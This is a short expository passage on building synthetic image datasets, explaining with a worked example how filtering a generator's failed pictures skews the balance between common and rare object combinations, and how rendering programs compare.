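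Filtering out a generator's failed pictures brings back part of the imbalance between common and rare combinations. If a generator succeeds on 95% of requests for a common combination and 20% for a rare one, a thousand requests for each leave 950 pictures of the first and 200 of the second. The builder can make up the difference by requesting more of the rare one, but only if the filter can recognise a correct picture of it. Rendering programs avoid this problem because they place each object as instructed, though they can only show objects that somebody has modelled.
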